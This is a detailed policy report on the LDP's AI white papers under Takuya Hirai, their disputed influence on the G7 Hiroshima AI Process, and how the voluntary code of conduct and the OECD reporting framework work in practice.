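# Takuya Hirai, the LDP's AI team and the Hiroshima AI Process

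## Hirai, the party's AI team and how its proposals reach the government

The Hiroshima AI Process is the Group of Seven's work on rules for advanced artificial intelligence. Japan launched it at the Hiroshima Summit in May 2023, during its year as G7 chair. By December the G7 leaders had agreed a short list of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Both are voluntary. Japan has since set up a Friends Group of other countries that support them.

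A few weeks before the summit, a team of lawmakers from the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party, had published a white paper on AI. Such a paper contains the party's policy proposals to the government and has no legal force. Among other things, the lawmakers wanted Japan to use its G7 presidency to shape international AI rules, which it soon set out to do. Party members have linked the paper to the Hiroshima AI Process, but how much the paper influenced the process is still disputed. There is also disagreement about how much a voluntary code affects AI companies and how much influence Japan gained.

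### Hirai, Taira and the lawyers

Takuya Hirai led the party body above that team. Born in Kagawa in 1958, he worked for the advertising company Dentsu and ran a regional broadcaster before he entered the House of Representatives in 2000. *HIRAI Takuya*, a career list from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, shows that he became chair of the LDP's committee on IT strategy in September 2009. Nine years later, in October 2018, he became minister in charge of IT policy, with science, space and intellectual property also in his portfolio.

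Hirai returned as minister for digital transformation under Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga. He probably took the post in September 2020, since Suga's cabinet took office on the 16th, although the official list gives October. Suga assigned him to create a Digital Agency, a central body to unify the separate IT systems of Japan's ministries. The agency opened on 1 September 2021 with Hirai as its first minister. He held that post for about a month, until Suga's cabinet resigned.

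Hirai did his later work on AI policy as head of the LDP's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the digital headquarters), a party body with no authority over any ministry. In February 2023 the party set up an AI project team under the headquarters, chaired by the lawmaker Masaaki Taira. Taira also chaired a sister team on web3, meaning internet services built on blockchains.

Taira's team wrote the 2023 and 2024 white papers with help from outsiders, including the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe. Sanbe's firm announced in his *AI White Paper* (2023) that the draft included recommendations from his working group. The white papers are therefore evidence of what the team agreed on rather than of Hirai's own views, which have to come from his speeches and interviews.

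Taira, like Hirai, has moved between party and government. *TAIRA Masaaki*, also from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, lists him as digital minister in Shigeru Ishiba's cabinet. *平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く(上)*, an interview with Taira by Kuramae and Ito (2026), adds that he was Japan's first minister for cyber security until October 2025. He now runs the party's cyber security headquarters.

### From hearing to ministry

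The LDP has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. By custom, the cabinet sends a bill to parliament only after the party's policy organs have approved it, so ministries have a reason to keep those organs informed. White papers go from the party to the government, but they involve many of the same people.

Taira's team held seven hearings for the 2023 paper. The paper's summary, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), names some of the experts the team quoted, including Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who thought the new language models would probably affect nearly all white-collar work. An annex to the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) lists 26 meetings between October 2025 and April 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at one and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind at another.

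The less famous names on that list matter more for the question of influence. Ministries or other national government bodies presented at 15 of the 26 meetings. The Cabinet Office presented the outline of the government's AI Basic Plan on 23 October 2025 and a draft on 10 December. In a good part of what the party calls hearings, the government is showing the party its own plans before finalizing them.

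The draft of the first paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), is dated 30 March 2023 and stamped "strictly confidential", but Sanbe's firm announced its publication that same day. The summary's file name shows that the word "draft" had been removed by 13 April. An outside working group of seven people, four of them attorneys, supported the lawmakers on the 2026 paper.

A team's paper represents only the team's views until the Policy Research Council, the LDP's main policy body, approves it. Taira announced on social media that the council had approved both the AI and the web3 white papers, which made them party policy. A page by nishio preserves his post beside a translated LDP news item.

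According to the same news item, the two teams submitted their papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his office on 9 May 2023. The Hiroshima Summit opened ten days later.

The government does not have to act on a party paper, but when it does, ministries sometimes acknowledge the link openly. The clearest case concerns Japan's AI Safety Institute, a small public body that works on methods for testing AI systems. On 19 December 2025, an LDP subcommittee issued an urgent proposal to strengthen the institute, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave ministers instructions on the same subject that day. Early in 2026, the Cabinet Office set the two texts side by side in slides titled *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応* ("Response based on the proposals, etc., of the LDP AI and Web3 Subcommittee").

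| What the LDP subcommittee asked for | What Takaichi told ministers | What the Cabinet Office planned |
|---|---|---|
| Raise staff from 30 to 60, with the British institute as the benchmark | Aim for 200, as in Britain | Strengthen the institute with 8.8 billion yen from the supplementary budget |
| Secondees from every ministry | Gather people from all ministries, industry and universities | The institute works out how many people it needs, and of what kind |
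| Pay above civil-service rates | (not in the extract) | The economy ministry and the institute's host agency adjust the pay rules |
| The Cabinet Office as joint supervisor | (not in the extract) | Prepare a change in the law |
| An AI summit in Japan soon | Host one as early as possible | Aim for 2028 or later, since Switzerland has 2027 |

Each of the party's requests has a matching government step, but joint preparation explains this better than persuasion does. The prime minister's instruction came on the same day as the proposal, so it cannot owe much to the proposal unless the two sides had already been talking. Takaichi's target was also more than three times the party's interim figure. The budget came before the proposal too. The proposal itself, the LDP's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), asks the government to spend the supplementary budget properly, so the subcommittee's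 members knew the budget was there.

The institute's creation two years earlier has a similar history. The party called for an AI safety institute on 14 December 2023, Kishida announced one later that month, and it opened in February 2024. The party's proposal may have sped up the decision, but the idea was already in circulation. Britain and the United States had moved to set up their own institutes in November 2023, and the party cited them as models.

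The party also times its papers to the government's calendar. Takaichi had ordered a fuller AI Basic Plan for the summer of 2026. In April, The Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years* cited a Kyodo report that the LDP was preparing an AI-for-science proposal for that plan. White Paper 2.0 followed on 19 May, and the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is dated 14 July.

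The party and the government also share advisers. The government's AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, dates from May 2023. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of the council's June 2025 meeting, lists Matsuo as chair. He is the professor whom the party quoted in 2023 and heard from again in February 2026. The lawyer Atsushi Okada also sat on the council, and later on the working group for the 2026 white paper. Because the same experts advise both sides, an idea that appears first in a party text and then in a government one may not have come from the party.

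### The AI papers in order

- **April 2023, AI White Paper** (AI project team): a call for a new national AI strategy, more domestic development, wider use of AI and a fresh approach to regulation.
- **14 December 2023, urgent proposal on AI safety** (digital headquarters): the LDP's *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), which called for business guidelines, a safety institute, a budget and full-time staff.
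- **11 April 2024, AI White Paper 2024** (AI project team): the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), a "Stage II" strategy to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.
- **19 December 2025, urgent proposal on the AI Safety Institute** (AI and web3 subcommittee): the five requests in the table above.
- **19 May 2026, AI White Paper 2.0** (AI and web3 subcommittee): a plan for an economy and a government built around AI agents.

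White Paper 2.0 refers to "three editions of our white papers". That count is correct if it includes the 2026 paper itself, but the phrase comes from a sentence about past achievements, so a separate 2025 edition may also exist. The December 2023 proposal is the only one of the five issued in the name of the headquarters Hirai led, without a team's name beneath it. It is therefore more closely connected to him than the others, though it is still an institutional text.

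The LDP's digital headquarters combines the AI white papers with its other teams' proposals in a larger package. *デジタル・ニッポン2024* (2024), for example, includes the AI paper alongside proposals on disaster response, cyber security and digital skills. The 2024 white paper also reached the communications ministry, which hosts it as a numbered reference document.

### What a G7 presidency can do

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The presidency passes to another member each January, and for that year the holder does much of the work a secretariat would do. It hosts the leaders' summit and the ministers' meetings, and it has real power over what the other governments spend their time on, because it chooses the themes and writes the first drafts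 of the group's statements.

The G7 chair does not control what the members decide. The group works by consensus, so a single member can hold up a text, and even an agreed text is not legally binding. Japan could propose the Hiroshima AI Process as chair, but the leaders of all the members had to approve the result. A chair also cannot keep its subject at the top of the agenda after its year ends, and Italy took over in January 2024. If Japan wanted the work to last, it needed other bodies to continue it, such as the Friends Group and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

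This limits what any Japanese party paper could have achieved in 2023. The LDP could press its own government to put AI on the agenda, but the content of the rules depended on six other governments and the EU.

### Soft law and hard law

Hard law, such as a statute or treaty, sets duties that a court or regulator can enforce. The EU's AI Act is hard law, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The Hiroshima principles and code are soft law, which covers guidelines, principles and voluntary codes. A company that ignores a soft-law code may lose customers or goodwill, but it breaks no law.

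Japan chose the soft approach at home too. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the AI Strategy Council favoured voluntary efforts by business from the start, and in June 2023 it told two ministries to merge their existing AI guidelines. The merged guidelines came out in April 2024 as the AI Guidelines for Business. The Cabinet Office's slides place the United States under non-regulation and export promotion, Japan under soft law, the EU under hard law and China under state control.

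Japan has had an AI Act since 2025. The act mostly organises the government's own work and carries no penalties for companies, and the LDP describes it as a soft-law approach. "Soft" here refers to the consequences for companies that do not comply, so a statute can also be soft law. The party has not always been content with voluntary rules. In early 2024, a group around the AI team drafted binding duties for the largest developers.

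### The new headquarters of October 2026

In October 2026 the party replaced its digital headquarters with an AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, still led by Hirai. *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合* (Akinai, 2026) reports that the new headquarters first met on 13 October and heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about cyberattacks that use AI. Lawmakers at the meeting wanted closer ties between Anthropic, the government's cyber security office and the AI Safety Institute.

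The government has a similarly named body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which held its first meeting on 22 October with Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara presiding. Kihara asked for a review of the AI Act and a further strengthening of the AI Safety Institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). The council can assign work to ministers, while Hirai's headquarters can only make proposals to them, although ministers sometimes respond quickly. On 23 October Taira's cyber headquarters took its own proposals to Takaichi. According to Akinai's *自民サイバー戦略本部、高市首相に提言* (2026), the communications minister said the same day that the ministry would respond with a study group and a budget request.

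## Whether the 2023 white paper led to the Hiroshima AI Process

Taira's team mentioned the G7 only once in its 2023 white paper. The LDP's draft of 30 March contains 30 recommendations, most about computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in government offices. In one, the lawmakers recommended that Japan take an active and strategic part in international rule-making on AI, using forums such as the G7 summit it was about to host. The party's claim to have helped start the Hiroshima AI Process rests on that sentence, the few pages around it, and the timing.

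### What the team wanted on rules

The team made the recommendation because it thought Japan's AI market would probably end up isolated if the country stayed far from American and European discussions of AI law. Since 2019 Japan had dealt with AI mainly through guidelines, leaving binding rules to the laws on particular fields such as medicine and transport. The team thought the arrival of large language models had weakened the case for this approach. The leading models came mostly from American and European companies, AI products were crossing borders, and the United States and the European Union had begun to look for compatible laws. In the team's view, choosing a completely different framework would eventually do Japan more harm than good.

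The team then sorted the dangers foreign lawmakers were addressing into three areas. The first, human rights and safety, included crime, the exploitation of children and disabled people, and mass surveillance. The second, national security, covered military use, cyberattacks, disinformation and the loss of data and technology to other countries. The third was interference in democratic processes, for example through deepfakes of politicians or a flood of AI-written comments on a bill. The team asked the government to study how the EU, the United States and China were regulating AI, and then work out measures for these areas, including legislation. This was a real shift for a party whose government had avoided AI laws for four years, although it was only a request for study.

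The team did not propose a new G7 process or a code of conduct for developers. It wanted Japan to "participate" in the rule-making, which was more modest than the leadership Kishida would soon talk about.

### The order of events in 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | The team's draft white paper comes out |
| 10 April | Kishida meets Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in Tokyo |
| Mid-April | The *Yomiuri Shimbun* obtains drafts of the G7 digital ministers' declaration |
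| 24 April | Date set for the first meeting of the government's AI Strategy Team |
| 29–30 April | G7 digital ministers meet in Takasaki |
| 9 May | Taira's team gives Kishida the white paper; Kishida announces the AI Strategy Council |
| 11 May | The council meets for the first time |
| 15 May | Kishida speaks publicly of a "Hiroshima AI Process" |
| 19–21 May | Hiroshima Summit; the leaders' communiqué of 20 May orders ministers to set up the process |
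| 7 September | G7 ministers agree an outline of principles and aim for a code of conduct |
| 30 October | G7 leaders welcome the principles and code for developers |
| Early December | G7 leaders agree the final package, including principles for all AI actors |

### The party's claim

In its urgent recommendations of 14 December 2023, Hirai's LDP headquarters said the white paper "etc." had been the *kikkake*, the trigger or occasion, for the government's work on AI policy to speed up. It listed what followed: Kishida's proposal of the Hiroshima AI Process, the AI Strategy Council, and two teams of officials, one of them for international strategy. The claim is fairly careful, since a *kikkake* need not be the main cause and "etc." leaves room for other triggers.

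Four months later Taira's team was less careful, calling the first paper the beginning of everything and Japan's AI "Big Bang" in the LDP's 2024 white paper. The team was writing about its own work, and it offered no evidence about the G7 in that passage. Akihisa Shiozaki, the team's executive director, had already discussed the party's proposals and the Hiroshima process in a talk in the summer of 2023. A CNET Japan item reposted by nishio describes him presenting them in that order, without any claim that one produced the other.

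The evidence for the white paper's influence seems strongest on domestic policy. When the team wrote its draft, the government had no plans for a new AI strategy that year, only a chapter on AI in a broader innovation plan. The team asked for a new strategy and a central body to run AI policy. Within six weeks, Kishida had set up an interministerial team and an expert council.

The formal handover of the white paper on 9 May cannot have prompted the government to act. *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, from Asia Business Daily, dated the team's first meeting to 24 April. By 2 May the *Yomiuri* was reporting plans for the council. Kishida announced it on the day he received the white paper, but at a separate meeting with six young people from the AI field. Jiji Press's report of that meeting mentioned ChatGPT, privacy, copyright and false information,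 but not the LDP. One of the guests, Fumiko Kudo of a body affiliated with the World Economic Forum, asked for international rules. If the white paper did prompt the government to act, it did so through the published draft or through private contacts in March and April.

### From Takamatsu to Takasaki

The rival account begins in April 2016, when Japan was also chairing the G7 and Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister and then communications minister, hosted the group's ministers for information technology in Takamatsu. She proposed a basic set of international rules for developing AI. The Japan Times reported eight principles, including human control of AI networks and respect for dignity and privacy. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a preview of the meeting, also listed protection against cyberattacks and an emergency stop for systems that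 got out of control.

Her ministry went on to publish draft development guidelines for international discussion in 2017 and guidelines for AI users in 2019, according to an October 2023 account by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation for the digital economy. In March 2019 the government adopted its own "human-centric" AI principles and took them to the G20, which Japan was chairing. The OECD adopted AI principles that May, and the G20 followed in June. The computer scientist Ken Sakamura, in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, presented these steps as one sequence starting in Takamatsu.

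Takaichi herself made the same connection in a message to the Friends Group, which went from her 2016 proposal to the launch of the Hiroshima process without mentioning the white paper (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). She has as much at stake in this version as Taira's team has in the other. The OECD principles had many authors besides Japan, so Japanese accounts probably give the Takamatsu proposal too much credit. It does show, though, that Japan was using its G7 years to promote AI rules long before the party had an AI team.

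The ministries discussed AI again at Takasaki. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* lists AI governance as one of six topics, alongside data flows, networks, the open internet, new technologies and competition policy. Japanese ministers Takeaki Matsumoto (communications), Taro Kono (digital affairs) and Yasutoshi Nishimura (economy) chaired the meeting jointly.

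According to a *Yomiuri* report carried by Asia News Network (2023), drafts of the declaration from mid-April called for consistent AI rules across the G7. Negotiators also considered a phrase on evaluating AI models under common standards. European governments resisted the language on consistent rules, apparently because they feared that Japan and the United States would use it to hold back tougher European regulation. The EU preferred to call intergovernmental talks on AI rules a long-term goal. Japan eventually got the word "interoperability" into the declaration, which meant that the members' different systems should be able to work together. The ministers also agreed to set up a forum on generative AI as soon as possible.

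### What the texts have in common

That forum is the closest thing to an origin in the public documents. The communications ministry later put the Takasaki and Hiroshima texts on one page, and both cover the same five themes: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use of generative AI. At Hiroshima, the leaders added a name, a G7 working group and their own authority, and they wanted results by the end of the year. 客観日本 (2023), a Japanese news site, interpreted the leaders' instruction at the time as building on Takasaki and on work already under way at the OECD.

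So the G7 had agreed on the substance of the process nine days before Taira's team handed over its paper. The team's draft had been public for a month by then, so it could have had some influence on the Takasaki text. But the *Yomiuri* drafts already included common AI rules only about two weeks after the team's draft appeared. On 10 April, ANI (2023), citing Kyodo, reported that the ministers were expected to discuss the dangers of AI. Seven governments and the EU had very likely been working on the AI part of the declaration since before the end of March.

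The team's three risk areas are not among the five themes either. Disinformation came up in both the team's work and the Hiroshima Process, but in the spring of 2023 it came up in nearly every discussion of ChatGPT. "Interoperability" is a better match. Taira's team had worried about Japan drifting away from Western rules, and Japan's negotiators fought for this word, which addressed the same worry. But the team thought Japan might need laws closer to those of Europe and America, whereas interoperability allowed Japan to keep its guidelines while others legislated.

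The code of conduct came later still. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the online ministers' meeting on 7 September, the G7 by then regarded a code for developers as an urgent task for the international community. The ministers agreed on an outline of the principles that would form its basis. Nothing in the white paper suggests such a code.

### What the people involved said

Kishida met Altman before any other G7 leader did, and some of his colleagues treated the meeting as part of how the Hiroshima process came about. Seiji Kihara, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, sat in on it. In a June newsletter from his support group, 木原誠二後援会's *せいじ便り 94号* (2023), he explained that the government had wanted to hear from developers directly, then discussed the need for international rules and the creation of the Hiroshima process. He did not mention the white paper, although as an LDP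 lawmaker he had good reason to credit his party. The omission is only weak evidence against the white paper's influence, because a short newsletter for voters leaves out a great deal.

Kishida publicly attributed the initiative to Japan's G7 presidency. According to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of the AI Strategy Council's first meeting on 11 May, he described AI as a cross-border problem on which the G7 chair had to show leadership in making rules. On 15 May, less than a week after he received the white paper, he said he wanted to drive a "Hiroshima AI Process", as reported in Asia News Network's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*. The short interval hints at a link, but the Takasaki agreement was also recent and the summit was four days away.

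The same minutes contain the best evidence for the party's influence. One council member argued that well-designed binding rules need not hurt innovation, and gave three grounds for such rules: serious human rights violations, national security and interference in democracy. The white paper lists the same three areas in the same order. The minutes do not name the speaker, but Atsushi Okada, the only practising lawyer on the council, had been in the working group that helped write the paper. The party had also questioned two other members, Matsuo and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, at its hearings, so three of the council's eight members had contributed to the white paper.

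Hideki Murai, Kishida's special adviser and head of the AI Strategy Team, told the council on 8 September that the outline just agreed by the G7 was based on a Japanese proposal. The council had discussed that proposal at its previous meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), so the white paper's advisers had a chance to comment on Japan's negotiating text. They could have given the same advice if the party had published nothing, and officials did the preparatory work. The Cabinet Office's *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) records that Murai and officials from across the ministries discussed Japan's stance on 12 July. Yoichi Iida, the communications ministry's special negotiator, attended as an observer, but nobody represented Taira's team.

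On this evidence, the white paper probably added political weight and some urgency to work that the ministries had already begun. The G7 would probably have discussed generative AI without it. Both the party's account and Takaichi's understate the role of ChatGPT, which heads of government were discussing less than six months after its launch. A participant at Takasaki told the *Yomiuri* that every minister there had talked about AI.

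### Evidence that would settle the question

Dated drafts of the Takasaki declaration would be the most useful documents. If a Japanese draft from January or February already contained a forum on generative AI, the white paper cannot have been its source. If the forum first appeared in April, with a note from an official citing the party's proposal, the party's claim would be much stronger. The drafts could also show that another government suggested the forum.

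For the summit, the equivalent would be Kishida's briefing papers from 9 to 15 May and any record of who thought of the name. Messages between Taira's team and Murai's office would also help, because it is unclear from the hearings who influenced whom. The Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency briefed Taira's team on AI policy at its first meeting, on 3 February, so the lawmakers may have heard the idea for the G7 recommendation from officials rather than thought of it themselves.

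### After the G7 texts: the AI Safety Institute

By the end of 2023, the G7 and other developments abroad were also influencing the party. In its December recommendations, Hirai's headquarters praised the government's speed but warned that the world was already looking beyond rule-making, though the G7 leaders had agreed their final package only that month. It cited Britain's AI summit, the British and American safety institutes, President Biden's executive order on AI, and guidelines for secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries, all from that autumn.

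Its main proposal was a Japanese safety institute. The headquarters wanted it to draw on several ministries and bring together experts in national security, cyber security and AI. It would develop standards, research safety and train people in AI governance, in cooperation with its British and American counterparts. The institute opened in February 2024, and by early April its head, Akiko Murakami, was taking part in a Japan Economic Foundation roundtable on whether AI was a friend or an enemy.

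Two months is very little time to create a public body, so officials had probably started before the party asked. The December request for domestic business guidelines certainly came after work on them had begun. The council had seen an outline on 8 September, and Hirai's headquarters acknowledged in the same document as its request that the government was working on them. The headquarters also asked the government to base the guidelines on the Hiroshima principles and code, and to consider legislation that would make companies follow them.

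## What the principles and code ask of AI developers, and whether voluntary rules are enough

The guiding principles and code of conduct that Hirai's headquarters wanted Japan to build on have the same eleven points. The principles, from October 2023, state each point briefly. In the code, the G7 turned the points into "actions" and added detail on how a developer might carry them out.

In December 2023 the G7 ministers extended the principles to "all AI actors", which includes companies that deploy or use AI as well as those that build it. Teramura and Iida (2025), two communications ministry officials, explain in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* that the eleven principles now apply to each group as far as they fit its role. The ministers also added a twelfth principle, on improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The code still has eleven actions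 and applies only to developers.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems". The G7 set no threshold of size or computing power, so companies decide for themselves whether they qualify. Under the code, they should match their efforts to the risk, which they also mostly judge themselves.

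**Testing before and after release.** Under Action 1, developers should find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using their own testers and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to learn how it fails or how someone could misuse it. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several stages, above all before release. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk to consider:

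- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias and breaches of the law, for example on privacy
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

Under Action 2, developers should keep looking for flaws and misuse once a system is on the market. The G7 suggests paying outsiders who report weaknesses.

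Action 4 is about sharing information with other developers, governments, researchers and the public. It covers evaluation results, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The G7 set no deadline for reporting incidents and named no authority to receive the reports.

For every significant release, a company should publish a report on its safety evaluations, the system's limits and the results of red-teaming (Action 3). It should also disclose its policies for managing risk and handling personal data, including what users type into its systems (Action 5).

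**Security.** Action 6 is mostly about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The G7 wants limited access, regular security reviews and a programme to detect threats from insiders.

Developers should use watermarks or similar techniques, "where technically feasible", so that people can recognise AI-generated content (Action 7). The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user.

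Under the code, companies should prioritize research on reducing risks (Action 8) and help develop international technical standards (Action 10). Action 9, on using AI against problems such as climate change and disease, is more about the benefits of AI than about controlling it.

Action 11, on data protection, has some of the softest wording in the code. The G7 only "encourages" companies to manage the quality of their training data and to respect privacy and copyright. The one firmer line is that they should comply with applicable laws, which are already binding.

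The code also comes close to prohibiting systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Organisations should not develop or deploy them, but the G7 did not appoint anyone to decide when a risk is substantial.

The G7 seems to have meant the code as a stopgap, since it asked organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". In their October 2023 statement, the G7 (2023) leaders also promised to review and update the principles and the code. Three years later, the code has the same eleven actions, and the main change is in how companies report on them.

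### The reporting framework

The G7 had promised in the code to develop ways to monitor it. During Italy's presidency in 2024 it gave this work to the OECD, which tested a questionnaire with companies that summer. The G7 settled the final version in December, and the OECD opened it to companies on 7 February 2025.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. They cover risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, content marking, safety research, and the wider benefits of AI. Each section lists the actions it relates to. Most questions are open-ended, and answers have no minimum length.

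The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website and says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Companies that report can use a Hiroshima Process brand, but the OECD warns that the brand is not an endorsement of their practices or a certification that they comply with the code.

The OECD published 19 reports in the spring of 2025. By December, 24 organisations in eight countries had reported, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026; HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process). Nine of these organisations were Japanese and seven were American. The Indian company Infosys added a 25th report on 29 December.

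By the end of November, the OECD had listed another 35 reports from 2026. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, so 44 have reported at least once. France went from no reports in 2025 to ten in 2026, more than any other country. It held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new questionnaire, so its recruiting as chair probably made a difference.

The record of the best-known AI developers is more mixed:

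| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026 (to 30 November) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Very likely (an American entry without a name) |
| Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks | Yes | No, though all three pledged one |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, though it pledged one |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |

Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only well-known developer of large models to join in 2026. Most of the other newcomers are small firms or organisations that mainly use AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP. Chinese developers appear to be ineligible. An organisation must come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation, and China is none of these.

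### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted to attract smaller companies and make the answers easier to compare. According to the OECD (2026), organisations now answer the questions that fit their role as model developers, application developers or deployers. At the launch, more than 50 organisations pledged to report, but fewer than half had done so by the end of November.

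The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick boxes with free text. Readers can now count how many organisations report a given practice, which they previously had to work out from essays of very different lengths.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* covers the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, which included new questions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This finding is useful because much of the danger from an agent depends on what it can access. But the organisations are reporting on themselves, and the OECD cannot tell whether the other 18 skip such assessments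 or just did not mention them.

### From Action 1 to OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's first report shows how much a reader can learn. Under Action 1, a developer should use "independent external testing". Two of the OECD's 2025 questions correspond to this. Question 1c is about how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development, and 1f is about its use of independent outside experts.

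In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answered yes to question 1f and referred readers to its answer to 1c, which described its work on GPT-4o, released in May 2024. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tried to make the model misbehave. They had access to different versions of it for several months before release. OpenAI also named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo, and linked to documents where it had published some of the results.

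Readers can check part of this, because the linked documents are public and METR and Apollo could object if OpenAI had misdescribed their work. It is much harder to find out what the testers discovered, which problems OpenAI fixed, and whether any finding delayed a release. OpenAI reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", so it chooses which ones to publish. Its main example was eleven months old when the report came out and did not show whether newer models had been treated the same way.

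OpenAI's rule for releases has a similar gap. The company wrote that a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. This is more concrete than anything in the code, but OpenAI decides which level a model has reached and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 1c with a single sentence that sends readers to a section of the company's own Transparency Hub, and most of its other answers are similar. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) puts the report at 10 pages, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 28 for Google's. The length is weak evidence of how well Anthropic tests its models, since the hub may contain more than OpenAI's essay. But Anthropic can change the hub at any time, so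 the report is a poor record of what the company was doing in April 2025.

### The case for voluntary rules

Speed is the most obvious advantage of voluntary rules. The G7 agreed on a code just over five months after launching the process, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. The comparison slightly overstates the G7's speed, because companies had no way to report on the code for another 15 months.

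Supporters also value the framework's low cost. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, argue that it is open "even to companies with limited resources" because it "requires no ISO-style audits". They would rather have a company admit that a measure is "not yet implemented" than claim perfection. A legal duty could discourage such admissions, since they might then lead to a fine.

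Companies told the three researchers that reporting had helped them find gaps between their policies and their practice. This is probably the best evidence that the framework changes anything inside a company, although it comes from organisations that chose to take part. In the same handbook, Koichi Takagi of the telecoms company KDDI describes giving the questionnaire to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources "within seconds" for staff to check. This is efficient, but a report written this way will contain little that the company had not already published.

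The compatibility argument matters most to Japan, whose negotiators had pushed for "interoperability" at Takasaki. The code lets jurisdictions apply it in their own ways, so the EU, which was finishing a binding law, and the United States, which had none, could both accept the same text. Salesforce, an American software company, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that a common framework makes AI governance less fragmented.

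The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents the framework as a complement to the EU's rules, but the OECD also warns companies that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework. A company that sells AI in Europe still has to meet the EU's requirements separately, and can at best reuse some of the paperwork.

### The case against relying on them

Bogen and colleagues support the framework and want to improve it, which makes their criticism more telling. They read the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. They found that most answers in the reports were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most companies did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do.

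Companies gave little detail partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?" On privacy, for instance, they tended to confirm that they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. Version 2.0 may make the answers easier to compare, but tick-box answers are no easier to verify than written ones.

The incentives are a deeper problem. Bogen and colleagues found that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and relied on their own published documents. Without more evidence of what companies do in practice, readers may see the reports as "one more compliance effort or public relations exercise". Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose whether anyone has independently audited parts of a report, who did so and what they found, but they do not call for compulsory audits.

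A voluntary code can still work if companies lose something by ignoring it. Customers might prefer suppliers that report, or governments might favour them in procurement, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. For that to happen, buyers must be able to tell a good report from a bad one, but companies objected when University of Tokyo researchers raised the idea of scoring or ranking the reports. There is little sign so far that staying out has hurt Meta or xAI.

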